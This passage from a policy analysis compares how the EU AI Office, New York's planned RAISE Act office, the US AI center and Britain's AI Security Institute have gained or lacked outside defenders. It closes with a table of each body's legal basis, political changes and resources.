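The same problem applies to its defenders. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the November package, but they were defending people's rights under EU digital law, and many would presumably have been content for another body to enforce those rights. Support for the office itself has been thinner. In mid-2025, when the office was about a year and a half old, a group of academics and campaigners wrote to the Commission's president asking for strict rules on the most capable models, and also for more staff at the office to enforce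 them.

Some developers may come to prefer the office to the alternatives. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all signed the code of practice that the office organised in 2025 to set out how developers can comply with the act. A company that has built its procedures around the code has a reason to want predictable enforcement from people who know the code. But, like mortgage lenders with the CFPB, it can value the code without wanting the office to investigate anyone.

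The office hasn't faced a hostile government either. A new Commission took over in December 2024, but Ursula von der Leyen remained its president. The office also had no power to fine model developers until it was two and a half years old, so it has had little time to make the enemies that enforcement usually brings.

### New York's office at age zero

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From 1 January 2027 a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and receive safety information and reports of serious incidents from large developers. The office will start with a statute, legal duties and firms that must answer to it, but no track record. The legislators and AI safety groups that fought for the act helped create the office, so they don't count as defenders it has gained. The act's opponents are already organised.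 In 2025 a campaign group funded by the AI industry chose Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the state assembly, as its first target. The greatest danger to the office is probably the draft law in Congress that would preempt state AI laws, which could leave the office open with little to enforce.

### Design, threats and timing

The four bodies do not clearly show that a statute makes defenders appear sooner. The US center has no statute, yet it drew the largest early show of support, a letter to Congress in October 2024. The letter came a month before a presidential election and two months before bills to make the center permanent would expire. The British institute's supporters faced no such deadline, since both main parties wanted to keep it. This difference in threat explains when supporters spoke up at least as well as any difference in how the bodies were designed.

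An agency's design seems to matter more for what its defenders have to do. In Britain they need to keep a prime minister interested, or persuade American companies to keep sharing models. In Brussels the duties continue unless legislators change the act, so supporters can concentrate on staff and enforcement. But Britain and the EU also have different political systems, and the British institute might have fared much worse under a prime minister who disliked it.

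| Body | Created | Legal basis | First change of political control | First recorded outside defence | Change in resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI center | November 2023 | Department's decision | January 2025, to a critical administration | October 2024, letter from more than 60 organisations | Up to $10 million a year in both 2024 and 2026 |
| British AI Security Institute | November 2023, from a taskforce begun that April | Ministers' decision | July 2024, to a supportive party | May 2025, a very small petition; December 2025, a call in Parliament for a stronger remit | £100 million for the taskforce; about $80 million a year by 2026, with £120 million more announced |
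| European AI Office | Early 2024 | Commission decision, with duties in the AI Act | None comparable; new Commission under the same president in December 2024 | Mid-2025, academics and campaigners asking for more staff | About 140 staff planned; more than 125 by 2025 |
| New York office | Law signed December 2025, in effect January 2027 | State statute | None yet | None beyond its creating coalition | Not yet in operation |
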